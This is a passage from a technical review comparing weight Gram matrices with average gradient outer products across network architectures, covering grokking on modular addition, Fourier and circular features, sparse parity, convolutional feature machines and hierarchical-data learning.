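where the diagonals wrap around the matrix and $\bar c_d$ is the mean of diagonal $d$. The 3-by-3 matrix above has a deviation of 0. Changing its bottom-right entry from 5 to 2 raises the deviation to $6/69$, or 0.09. A matrix of identical entries also scores 0, so a low value is a sign of useful structure only if the diagonals differ from one another.

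In the RFM, circulant deviation improved steadily during the first ten iterations, even when test loss did not change. In the networks, circulant deviation or the AGOP's similarity to its final form improved during 5 to 10 epochs in which test loss did not. Circulant deviation improved later for addition and subtraction than for the other operations. These measures make grokking look gradual, but researchers can define them only after seeing a trained model.

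### Do the stripes matter?

Mallinar and colleagues tested this by building the structure into the inputs. They filled $C$ with a random circulant matrix and multiplied every input by a root of the resulting block matrix. An ordinary kernel machine, which learns no features, then solved addition and multiplication and did better than an RFM that had to learn its features. Networks trained on 17.5% of the questions reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs on ordinary one-hot inputs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that circulant structure in the inputs helps the network generalize and that the choice of circulant matrix matters little.

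A related experiment replaced weight decay with a penalty on the trace of the AGOP. Under the neural feature ansatz, shrinking the AGOP should have much the same effect as shrinking the weights. In a setting where an unregularized network failed to generalize, adding either weight decay or the AGOP penalty led to grokking. This result fits the ansatz, though penalizing steep gradients might help for other reasons.

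Circulant matrices help because they are closely tied to Fourier analysis, which describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The Fourier multiplication algorithm transforms both one-hot vectors into waves, multiplies them frequency by frequency and transforms the result back. For general input vectors $u$ and $v$, its output for answer $\ell$ is

$$f_\ell(u,v) = \sum_{a+b\,\equiv\,\ell\ (\mathrm{mod}\ p)} u_a v_b .$$

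Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes this function for subtraction, and the argument for addition is similar. In their proof, the kernel machine has a separate feature matrix for each output and is trained on every question, whereas an RFM uses one matrix for all outputs and is trained on a subset.

The AGOP of this function is exactly block-circulant, with identity matrices as its diagonal blocks. Each entry of $C$ is the share of training questions in which $a-b$ has a particular remainder, and that share is constant along each wrapped diagonal. Because the AGOP depends only on the function, its circulant structure gives little information about the weights, unlike a circulant $W^\top W$. For this solution, the entries of $C$ average only 1/61 of the AGOP's diagonal entries, so the concern about inflated correlations is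 realistic.

### Circles in transformers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers learn an algorithm for modular addition that turns addition into rotation about a circle. They divide training into memorization, formation of the general circuit, and cleanup, in which the network removes the memorized answers. Like Mallinar and colleagues, they find that the useful structure builds up gradually before test accuracy jumps.

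The circles and the stripes are two views of the same structure. Suppose the embedding of number $a$ contains a cosine and a sine for each frequency $f$ that the network uses:

$$E_a = \big(r_f\cos(\omega_f a),\ r_f\sin(\omega_f a)\big)_f, \qquad \omega_f = \frac{2\pi f}{p}.$$

The size $r_f$ is the same for the cosine and the sine, so each frequency places the numbers on a circle. If $W$ is the embedding matrix, its column for number $a$ is $E_a$, and the entries of $W^\top W$ in one-hot coordinates are

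$$E_a^\top E_b = \sum_f r_f^2\big(\cos\omega_f a\cos\omega_f b + \sin\omega_f a\sin\omega_f b\big) = \sum_f r_f^2\cos\big(\omega_f(a-b)\big).$$

Each entry depends only on $a-b$, so this table of inner products, known as a Gram matrix, is circulant. With $p=5$ and a single frequency, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}
1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31\\
0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81\\
-0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81\\
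-0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31\\
0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine and sine need equal weights for the Gram matrix to be circulant. If the embedding kept the cosine and dropped the sine, each entry would be $\cos\omega a\cos\omega b$, half of which depends on $a+b$ instead of $a-b$, and the circulant deviation would be 0.5 for odd $p$. Conversely, for odd $p$, every circulant Gram matrix is a sum of cosines of the form $\cos\omega(a-b)$ plus a constant, because the Fourier transform diagonalizes circulant matrices.

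The number of frequencies changes how the matrix looks. With $p=5$ there are two possible frequencies, and using both at equal strength gives 2 on the diagonal and $-0.5$ everywhere else. For any odd $p$, using all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies equally gives

$$W^\top W \propto I - \frac{1}{p}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is the form that Mallinar and colleagues found in the diagonal blocks $A$. Such a block has no visible stripes, though it contains every frequency.

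McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn about $p/2$ frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number sharply, and earlier studies of networks with embeddings typically found between three and seven. A transformer whose embedding uses five frequencies would have a $W^\top W$ of rank 10 with clear stripes, whereas Mallinar and colleagues' networks had features of high rank. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number drops, but attention isn't needed to explain it, since embeddings and depth also reduce the number in fully connected networks.

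### The clock and the pizza

Putting numbers on circles doesn't complete the addition. The network still has to combine the two positions, and researchers have disagreed about whether different transformers do this differently. In the "clock" solution, the attention layer adds the two angles and produces the point

$$\big(\cos\omega(a+b),\ \sin\omega(a+b)\big).$$

This requires multiplying coordinates of one embedding by coordinates of the other. Zhong and colleagues described an alternative in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which they found in transformers that give equal attention to both numbers. In the "pizza" solution, the network averages the two points:

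$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

On a clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, half their sum, and later layers can double the angle to get 8. But the midpoint between 0 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which gives no direction. With an odd modulus, two points never cancel exactly, but some pairs nearly do, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs. According to McCracken and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues could change which solution appeared by changing the training settings, and some networks contained both.

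Both solutions start from the same circular embeddings, so $W^\top W$ at the embedding is circulant in both. Measuring circulant deviation there could not distinguish them. That would require examining what the network does after attention.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both solutions and those of fully connected networks are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 61 has no factors to use this way, but each frequency arranges the numbers differently around its circle. A neuron responds to numbers in one part of a circle, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer.

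McCracken and colleagues prove that on the order of $\log p$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a good margin with high probability. A single frequency can also solve the task, but with $p=61$ the correct answer's score would beat its neighbours' by only about 0.5%. In fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, they could replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves and keep the network's accuracy. Later layers of transformers more often needed waves in $a+b$ as well as separate waves in $a$ and $b$.

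The shared algorithm is described so loosely that almost any network built from wave-like neurons would match it. The evidence that the neurons are wave-like is more informative, because it shows that first layers in both architectures pick out the same kind of feature, even if later layers differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went on to challenge the distinction between clock and pizza directly. For $p=59$, they collected all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency after attention and examined the shape of their joint activity before the nonlinearity:

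| Network | How it combines the two embeddings | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sum | Adds them | Disc |
| Transformer, uniform attention ("pizza") | Equal attention to both | Disc |
| Transformer, learned attention ("clock") | Learned attention | Disc |
| Fully connected, concatenation | Places them end to end | Torus |

In the three networks with a disc, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. The network with concatenated inputs needed four dimensions, each explaining about 25%. Zhong and colleagues had trained the two transformers in this comparison themselves, so a change in training can't explain why the "clock" model had the pizza's shape.

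The important difference here is between adding the two inputs and keeping them separate, not between attention and its absence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues model the activity of neuron $i$ as

$$\cos(\omega a + \phi_i) + \cos(\omega b + \psi_i).$$

If both numbers reach the neuron through the same weights, the phases are equal, $\phi_i=\psi_i$, which gives the disc. With separate weights, the phases can be independent, which gives a torus.

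The phases also determine the off-diagonal block of $W^\top W$ in one-hot coordinates. With $m$ neurons at one frequency, its entries are $\sum_i\cos(\omega a+\phi_i)\cos(\omega b+\psi_i)$. If $\phi_i=\psi_i$ and the phases are evenly spread, this sum is $\frac{m}{2}\cos\omega(a-b)$, which gives strong stripes. If $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are independent, the sum has mean zero and its typical size grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. So a network that shares weights between positions should have stronger stripes in $C$ than one that doesn't. Mallinar and colleagues' networks used separate weights for the two numbers, so we would expect their stripes to be faint.

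### Longer sums and recurrent networks

Adding two numbers makes little use of a network's recurrence. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to longer sequences. The network receives $k$ elements of a group and predicts the result of combining them in order. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Modular addition is the case with $k=2$ and a cyclic group, whose elements add like hours on a clock.

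Marchetti and colleagues show that two-layer networks with very small initial weights learn the task one irreducible representation at a time. Irreducible representations are the basic building blocks of a group's structure, and for a cyclic group they correspond to frequencies. The theory assumes polynomial nonlinearities and training on every possible sequence. The order in which the network learns the representations depends on how strongly each one appears in the input encoding. Comparisons between architectures can therefore be misleading if the encodings differ, because a different encoding can change which features a network learns first.

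The cost of the solution does depend on the architecture. For a cyclic group with $|G|$ elements, their construction for a two-layer network needs $(k+1)2^{k-1}\lfloor |G|/2\rfloor$ hidden units. A recurrent network can combine the elements one after another with a fixed number of units, and a deep network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel. For 11 elements, the constructions need:

| Sequence length | Two-layer network | Recurrent network | Deep network |
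|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 units | 30 units, 1 update | 1 hidden layer of 30 |
| 4 | 200 units | 30 units, 3 updates | 2 hidden layers of 60 and 30 |
| 8 | 5,760 units | 30 units, 7 updates | 3 hidden layers of 120, 60 and 30 |

In 2,205 training runs, two-layer networks needed widths close to those given by the formula to learn the task exactly. Marchetti and colleagues construct the recurrent and deep solutions but do not prove that gradient descent finds them. Recurrent networks trained on pairs of numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock provide partial evidence that it does. Their output weights specialized to single representations, and the recurrent matrix became roughly block-diagonal, with little mixing between representations, as in the construction.

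The constructed recurrent network also allows an exact test of the ansatz. Its recurrent matrix is $W_{\text{mix}} = W_{\text{left}}W_{\text{out}}$, where $W_{\text{out}}$ decodes the running total from the hidden state and $W_{\text{left}}$ encodes it again for the next addition. Therefore

$$W_{\text{mix}}^\top W_{\text{mix}} = W_{\text{out}}^\top\left(W_{\text{left}}^\top W_{\text{left}}\right)W_{\text{out}} .$$

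The matrix in brackets is the circulant Gram matrix from before. For a cyclic group with centred one-hot inputs and equally weighted frequencies, it is proportional to $I-\frac{1}{p}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ sum to zero, so $W_{\text{mix}}^\top W_{\text{mix}}$ is proportional to $W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}$.

The AGOP at the hidden state is also $W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}$. Adding another number only shifts the running total around the circle, so later steps rearrange the gradients without stretching or shrinking them. The ansatz therefore holds with exponent 1 at every time step and for every sequence length. In the linear recurrent example that remembers one quantity and forgets another, the exponent changed with the length. Whether a single exponent works for a recurrent layer can therefore depend on the task. Marchetti and colleagues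 examine the weights but not the AGOP, so it remains an open question whether trained recurrent networks come close to this ideal.

### Two update rules, two circulant matrices

RFMs allow a cleaner comparison because one can change only the rule for learning features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP in the RFM's update with FACT, their exact formula for $W^\top W$ at convergence. To keep the algorithm stable, they geometrically averaged each new matrix with the previous one. They ran both versions for 75 iterations on addition modulo 61, training on the same half of the questions.

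Both versions grokked and reached 100% test accuracy. Both learned block-circulant matrices, but the matrices differed. This agrees with the experiments on random circulant inputs, in which almost any circulant worked. A model can evidently weight the frequencies in many different ways and still learn addition modulo 61.

This result limits what we can infer about a neural network's mechanism from circulant features. A network with a circulant $W^\top W$ could be following the AGOP, FACT or some other rule that respects the symmetry of addition. Distinguishing these rules would require comparing the network's particular circulant with those of the two RFMs on the same training questions. The comparison would also need many runs, because random initial weights might lead two networks to different frequencies.

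### Which comparisons match

| Comparison | What matches | What differs or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| $W^\top W$ and AGOP in a fully connected network (Mallinar and colleagues) | Network, task, split and one-hot inputs | Correlation for $C$ alone |
| Fully connected network and AGOP-based RFM (Mallinar and colleagues) | Tasks, modulus 61 and one-hot inputs | Numerical correlation between the two models' matrices |
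| FACT-based and AGOP-based RFM (Boix-Adsera and colleagues) | Addition modulo 61, split and one-hot inputs | Corresponding neural network |
| Transformers and fully connected networks (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Addition modulo 59 and learned embeddings | AGOP; the transformers came from an earlier study |
| Two-layer and recurrent networks (Marchetti and colleagues) | Family of tasks | AGOP; the trained recurrent networks used a different group from the width experiments |

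None of these studies measures the feature correlation of a transformer, recurrent network or convolutional network on the task that Mallinar and colleagues used. The transformer results also come from a different input space. Both numbers share a transformer's embedding, so its $W^\top W$ is 61-by-61 and has no counterpart to the block $C$, in which Mallinar and colleagues measured circulant deviation. To compare a transformer with a fully connected network, one could write the transformer's first operation on each number as a separate block, despite the shared weights, and take gradients with respect to both one-hot inputs.

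A convolutional network would need a different control. If its filter wraps around the 61 input entries, the layer multiplies by a circulant matrix even before training. Its circulant deviation would be zero from the start, so only the strengths of the frequencies could show what it had learned.

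## Controlled tests on sparse, local and hierarchical tasks

A researcher who generates the data knows which inputs determine the label. They can then compare $W^\top W$ and the AGOP with the correct answer as well as with each other, and repeat the comparison for every architecture. This is a stricter test than a feature correlation on photographs, where both matrices could concentrate on the same wrong inputs. Modular addition doesn't allow it, because its EGOP is undefined. (The worked examples in this section follow from the definitions and from formulas in the named papers. They do not come from published experiments.)

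### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a list of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner has to find those $k$ numbers. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible sets, and finding a set that is only partly right doesn't help narrow the search, because the product of any set other than the correct one has zero correlation with the label.

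If the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, its slope along $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$, which squares to 1, and products of two different slopes average to zero. The label's EGOP therefore has a 1 on the diagonal for each relevant input and zeros everywhere else.

But this answer assumes a particular formula for the values between $-1$ and $1$, which never occur in the data. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)^2/2 - 1$ agree on all four possible inputs, yet their EGOPs are

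$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Adding $x_4^2 - 1$ to either function changes no label but creates a slope along the irrelevant input $x_4$. To avoid this ambiguity, one can replace each derivative with half the difference between the outputs at $x_i = 1$ and $x_i = -1$. Every function that computes the parity then has the same matrix.

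The weights have a similar freedom. A single neuron can compute a parity of any size by applying a wave-shaped function to the sum of the relevant inputs. Its $W^\top W$ is a block of equal entries, which for $k = 3$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the diagonal answer, even though the neuron uses exactly the relevant inputs. The share of the trace on the relevant inputs is therefore a fairer measure of success than an entry-by-entry correlation.

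*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested which networks can learn sparse parity. Each example had up to 30 inputs, its label was the parity of two to four of them, and every training step used a fresh batch of random examples.

| Network | Batch sizes at which it learned |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU or polynomial units | 1 to 1,024 |
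| Single neurons with zigzag, polynomial or sine-shaped responses | 1 to 1,024 |
| PolyNet, which multiplies $k$ linear functions of the input | 1 to 1,024 |
| One hidden layer with only $k$ units | 16 and above |
| Simplified transformer | 16 and above |

A network counted as having learned if it reached 100% accuracy in at least 20% of 25 runs at one of four learning rates. Barak and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam and over a smaller range of settings, so its weaker results aren't clear evidence against attention. The list includes no convolutional or recurrent network.

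Most of the networks showed no improvement for a long time and then learned abruptly. Barak and colleagues' theory shows that the gradient is slightly larger on the relevant inputs from the start, so the right weights grow steadily while the error stays near 50%. They also give several reasons to reject the idea that the networks searched at random until they found the right inputs. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs no network finished much sooner than usual. Training time also depended strongly on the initial weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

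A small case shows how the gradient can identify the inputs before the network predicts anything. Let the label be $y = x_1x_2$ and let one neuron compute $(w^\top x)^2$. The average of $y$ times the neuron's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot 2(w^\top x)\,x\,\right] = (2w_2,\ 2w_1,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0),$$

which is zero on every irrelevant input. With ReLU units the irrelevant entries are smaller than the relevant ones but not zero. This may be why the wider polynomial networks were the ones that learned without a plateau.

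Kernel machines that learn features find the same inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran RFMs on parities with 50 inputs, using 500 examples for $k = 2$, 5,000 for $k = 3$ and 50,000 for $k = 4$. After five iterations, the AGOP and FACT versions had nearly identical feature matrices, both concentrated on the relevant inputs. With only 25,000 examples for $k = 4$, the FACT version learned abruptly, as neural networks do.

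The same two algorithms learned different matrices on modular addition, but parity allows less difference between them because every relevant input plays the same role. Parity is therefore a good way to test whether a method finds the right inputs, but it does little to show which rule the method follows. The resemblance to networks here is also in the pattern of learning, rather than a measured correlation between an RFM's matrix and a network's. The closest measurement is the feature correlation of the fully connected network on the chain-monomial task.

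### Small signals in noisy images

Convolutional networks should have an advantage when the relevant part of the input is small and can appear anywhere. Karp, Winston, Li and Singh designed a test of this in *Local signal adaptivity* (2021), and Beaglehole and colleagues later reused it. In one version, a large image of random noise contains black or white horizontal bars at a random position. In the other, it contains a handwritten digit.

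A network can solve such a task by ignoring weak responses. Suppose a filter's response to noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each of 1,000 separate patches, and the signal adds 5 at one of them. If the network sums all the responses, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 32 and hides the signal. If it first discards every response below 4, an average of only 0.03 noise responses remain, while the signal remains 84% of the time.

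Karp and colleagues found that convolutional networks learn to suppress noise in this way, but that the matching convolutional neural tangent kernels (CNTKs) do not. A CNTK describes a very wide convolutional network in the lazy regime, so it keeps the architecture of the trained network without feature learning. The networks far outperformed the kernels when the noise was strong.

Beaglehole and colleagues asked whether the patch AGOP could close this gap. Their convolutional recursive feature machine (ConvRFM) follows the same steps as an RFM, but it fits a convolutional kernel machine and uses the matrix $M$ to rescale patches instead of whole inputs. After each fit, it replaces $M$ with the predictor's patch AGOP.

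For a network with one hidden layer, the kernel compares two images patch by patch:

$$K_M(x,z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\kappa\left(M^{1/2}x_p,\ M^{1/2}z_p\right),$$

where $x_p$ and $z_p$ are the patches at position $p$ and $\kappa$ is a similarity function that depends on the network's nonlinearity. ConvRFM uses the AGOP itself, so it corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the ansatz.

Deep ConvRFM extends this to several layers. After running ConvRFM on one layer's input, it draws $k$ random filters from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $M$, applies them and a nonlinearity to the images, and runs ConvRFM again on the result. On average, $W^\top W$ for these random filters equals $kM$. The algorithm therefore builds the ansatz into every layer without backpropagation, and the filters are otherwise random.

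On both noisy tasks, the convolutional network, ConvRFM and Deep ConvRFM far outperformed the fixed kernel. Deep ConvRFM was up to 5% better than ConvRFM at recognising the digits. On standard image datasets, ConvRFM and Deep ConvRFM beat the fixed kernel in almost every case, and consistently where the convolutional network also beat it. Learning features in more layers kept improving accuracy on the noisy tasks, on SVHN and on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits.

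The AGOP can't do the thresholding by itself. $M$ is a linear map applied identically to every patch, so it can't amplify one location and suppress another. It can only remove noise within a patch. For example, if the signal in a 3-by-3 patch lies along one direction, keeping only that direction removes eight ninths of the noise energy. The kernel's nonlinearity has to do the thresholding. These results therefore show that a fixed nonlinearity was enough once the kernel had the right linear filter.

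### Edge detectors without a trained network

On SVHN house numbers, the top eigenvectors of ConvRFM's feature matrix looked like edge detectors, both with 3-by-3 patches and the CNTK and with 7-by-7 patches and a different kernel. The matrices learned from house numbers also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs, which are much larger and show different objects. Training on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs gave similar results, with separate eigenvectors for horizontal, vertical and diagonal edges. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied the first-layer $W^\top W$ of a matching convolutional network to the same house numbers, it highlighted the same edges.

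Since ConvRFM has no trained filters, the experiment shows that fitting a kernel and taking its patch AGOP is sufficient to produce edge detectors.

Beaglehole and colleagues go further and call the AGOP the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks. Their experiment doesn't support that, because other procedures produce edge detectors too. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, obtain them with no gradients of a fitted predictor. Their algorithm, Neural LoFi, computes a label-weighted average of the data at each layer:

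$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, z_i z_i^\top ,$$

where $z_i$ is the layer's representation of example $i$. For images it also averages over positions. The algorithm keeps the eigenvectors with the largest positive or negative eigenvalues, applies a random nonlinear map to the result, and moves on to the next layer.

Dandi and colleagues used this to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. With equal numbers of each and labels of $+1$ and $-1$, $C$ is half the difference between the two classes' average patch matrices. Its leading eigenvectors were a colour filter followed by filters for local contrast and edges. Two quite different rules lead to edges, so an edge detector in a network's first layer is weak evidence of which rule the network followed. A better test would compare the filters and relative strengths that each rule predicts with those of the network.

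Memory and computing time have limited this kind of test. Beaglehole and colleagues had to store each image as a set of overlapping patches to take gradients with respect to patches, and the memory this required restricted their experiments with Deep ConvRFM. They also cite an estimate that computing one strong convolutional kernel on CIFAR-10 takes 300 to 500 GPU hours.

### The random hierarchy model

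Edges are local features, but images and sentences also have parts made of smaller parts. The random hierarchy model generates artificial text with this structure. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to compare convolutional networks with transformers.

The model starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with $s$ symbols from the next level, using one of $m$ equally likely rules. It then does the same to each new symbol, for a total of $L$ levels. With $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, one symbol becomes two, then four, then eight visible tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols, and the rules at a level are the same at every position. No two symbols can produce the same sequence, so each group of tokens has exactly one possible parent. The learner sees every token except the last, which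 it has to predict.

A learner could in principle memorise what follows every possible context, but the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length. Recovering the hidden symbols is far more efficient, because two pairs of tokens with the same parent are interchangeable. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that networks find the hidden symbols through correlations, which weaken with distance in the tree. For two symbols $D$ links apart, neither an ancestor of the other, the average squared correlation is approximately

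$$\frac{1-f}{v^3\, m^{D}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}} .$$

This gives a rough estimate of how many examples a learner needs. With $P$ examples, chance alone produces squared correlations of about $1/(v^2P)$, so the real correlation can be distinguished from noise only when $P$ exceeds $v\,m^{D}/(1-f)$. The table applies this estimate to eight-token sequences with $v = 8$ and $m = 4$.

| Part of the context | Links from the last token to each token | Examples needed | Links to their shared hidden symbol | Examples needed |
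|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 7 | 2 | 256 | | |
| Tokens 5 and 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 3 | 1,024 |
| Tokens 1 to 4 | 6 | 65,536 | 4 | 4,096 |

Both columns imply that networks learn nearby structure first and the top of the hierarchy last. Earlier studies of networks on hierarchical data found this order, and learning longer-range correlations corresponds to recovering deeper levels of the hierarchy.

The difference between the columns suggests why architecture matters. A learner that can already translate pairs of tokens into hidden symbols can learn from stronger correlations. A convolutional filter that learns to translate the pair at positions 5 and 6 can immediately translate the pairs at 1 and 2 and at 3 and 4, because the same filter is applied to each pair. A network without shared filters has to learn each distant pair from that pair's weak correlation with the last token.

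Cagnetta and colleagues predict on these grounds that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers as data increase, and their experiments confirm it. This comparison is better controlled than any between the ImageNet networks and the GPT model, because both architectures learn the same task from the same source of data. However, the task's design favours convolution, because its tree divides the text into regular blocks that match the windows of a convolutional network, whereas natural sentences have no such fixed blocks.

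Weight sharing alone can't explain the result, because a transformer also applies the same matrices at every token. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in restriction to neighbouring tokens, so it has to learn which tokens to attend to. To separate the effects of weight sharing and locality, Cagnetta and colleagues also include a locally connected network, which has the small windows of a convolutional network but different weights at each position.

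Their theory concerns correlations in the data, not the AGOP. The model would still make a good test of the ansatz, because its interchangeable pairs are known. With $v = 8$ and $m = 4$, there are 32 valid pairs in 8 groups of 4. A layer that receives each pair as a one-hot vector and has learned the grammar should respond identically to all four pairs in a group. Its $W^\top W$ and its AGOP would then each have rank at most 8. The same check works for a convolutional filter and for the value matrix of an attention layer.

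### Learning in stages

Sparse parity and the random hierarchy model both involve sudden or step-by-step learning, and part of the explanation does not depend on architecture. Many networks add up the contributions of separate units, and each contribution is a product of at least two sets of weights. If all of a unit's weights are zero, a small change to any one set leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and the unit stays inactive. A network that has made the best use of its active units therefore stops improving, even if activating another would reduce the error. Such a point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the error is not at a minimum.

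Take a unit that contributes $a\,w^\top x$, and let $s$ be the average of the error times the input. While the unit is small, gradient flow gives

$$\dot a = w^\top s, \qquad \dot w = a\,s .$$

The unit grows exponentially at rate $\|s\|$, and as it grows, $w$ turns towards $s$ or directly away from it. Distinct stages require small initial weights. For example, if two independent units have rates of 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, they reach a size of about 1 at times 3.5 and 6.9, and the error plateaus in between. If they start at 0.5, the times are 0.35 and 0.69, which are too close together to appear as separate stages.

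The unit that becomes active depends on the architecture:

- In a fully connected network it is a hidden neuron.
- In a convolutional network it is a filter, and $s$ adds up the patches at all positions.
- In an attention layer it is a head. With tiny weights, a head gives equal attention to every token, so its value and output weights can grow first. The gradients of its query and key weights contain more small factors, so those weights follow later.

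*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites a paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, which proposes that saddle-to-saddle dynamics of this kind explain why networks with different architectures tend to learn simple solutions.

This picture supports the ansatz. When a linear unit becomes active with $a = \|w\|$, it adds $\|w\|^2$ to $W^\top W$ and $\|w\|^4$ to the AGOP, both along the direction of $w$. The two matrices therefore gain their directions in the same order, and if the directions stay separate, $W^\top W$ is proportional to the AGOP raised to the power 1/2. The argument applies to a first layer whose units grow one at a time from almost nothing, whereas pretrained networks start with much larger weights.

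Experiments provide direct evidence that different architectures prefer the same simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. After training, the experimenters shuffled one kind of feature between examples and measured the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling all the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, but shuffling the simplest one reduced it to about 0.5. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (gated recurrent networks) all showed this pattern, as did large convolutional networks trained on images that combine MNIST digits with CIFAR photographs.

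On such data, $W^\top W$ and the AGOP could match perfectly while both leave out most of the predictive inputs. The EGOP doesn't determine which inputs they should include, because several functions fit every label. A controlled task has a unique correct answer only if its designer rules out shortcuts.

The stages are also less distinct in ordinary training. Dandi and colleagues trained four-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked how closely each layer's main directions matched those chosen by Neural LoFi. When they trained one layer at a time, each layer's match rose in a clear step while that layer was being trained. When they trained all the layers together, the clear steps disappeared.

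### When a kernel's AGOP finds the right directions

RFMs and ConvRFM compute the AGOP of a predictor that may still be poor. Two theoretical results from 2026 appear to differ on whether such a predictor's gradients already point in the right directions.

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* gives the positive result, for a target polynomial that depends on $d$ inputs only through a few directions. If the polynomial's terms up to degree $p$ involve all of those directions, about $d^{p+\delta}$ examples are enough for the AGOP's top eigenvectors to recover them, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, even if the full polynomial has a much higher degree.

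One of the paper's test functions is, up to scaling, a linear term plus a fourth-degree polynomial, both in the same single direction. The direction can be found from the linear term with slightly more than $d$ examples, whereas an ordinary kernel machine needs about $d^4$ to predict accurately. With $d = 100$, that means perhaps a thousand examples to find the direction and 100 million for the kernel machine. In the experiments, the AGOP contained the right directions while the test error was still large, and further RFM iterations reduced the error.

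Dandi and colleagues prove the negative result for RFMs in a comparison with Neural LoFi. Their target is purely quadratic, so it has no linear part that could reveal the relevant directions. With at most $d^{2-\delta}$ examples, the share of the AGOP's trace that lies in those directions tends to zero as $d$ grows. Neural LoFi finds the same directions with somewhat more than $d\log d$ examples.

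| | Recovery result | Failure result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each $+1$ or $-1$ | Gaussian |
| Target | Polynomial whose terms up to degree $p$ involve every relevant direction | Purely quadratic |
| Examples | About $d^{p+\delta}$ | At most $d^{2-\delta}$ |
| Kernel | Inner-product kernels that include every degree up to $p$ | Degree two only |
| Relevant directions | Must not concentrate on too few inputs | No such condition |
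| AGOP averaged over | Training inputs | New inputs |
| Measure of success | Angle of the top eigenvectors | Share of the trace |

The theorems don't conflict. For a purely quadratic target, $p$ has to be 2, so the recovery result applies only with more than $d^2$ examples, and the failure result applies with fewer than $d^2$.

The measure of success matters as much as the number of examples. A matrix can have the right top eigenvectors even when most of its trace is spread over many other, weaker directions. This happens in Dandi and colleagues' setting when the kernel machine has a very large ridge penalty, which shrinks its predictions. The fitted quadratic is then proportional to the average that Neural LoFi uses, apart from a negligible shift, and the AGOP is proportional to the square of that matrix. Squaring preserves the eigenvectors, so both methods find the same directions.

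For instance, a task might have one relevant direction, 10,000 inputs and 10 million examples, which is a fifth of the number of quadratic coefficients. If the relevant direction has an AGOP eigenvalue of 1, the noise adds about 5 to the trace, so the relevant share is about 17%. But each noise direction has an eigenvalue of about 0.002 or less, so the top eigenvector is almost exactly the relevant direction. The 17% share is also a large improvement on the initial one part in 10,000. Later iterations can build on that improvement, so a vanishing share is weaker evidence against RFMs than it first appears.

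The parity experiments support the same conclusion. RFMs learned the two-input parity from 500 examples with $d = 50$, where there are 1,225 possible pairs of inputs. The recovery theorem does not cover this result because it assumes that the relevant directions are not concentrated on a few inputs, and in sparse parity each direction lies along a single input. The experiments accompanying the theorem, which include directions that involve only about 4 of 100 inputs, suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary.

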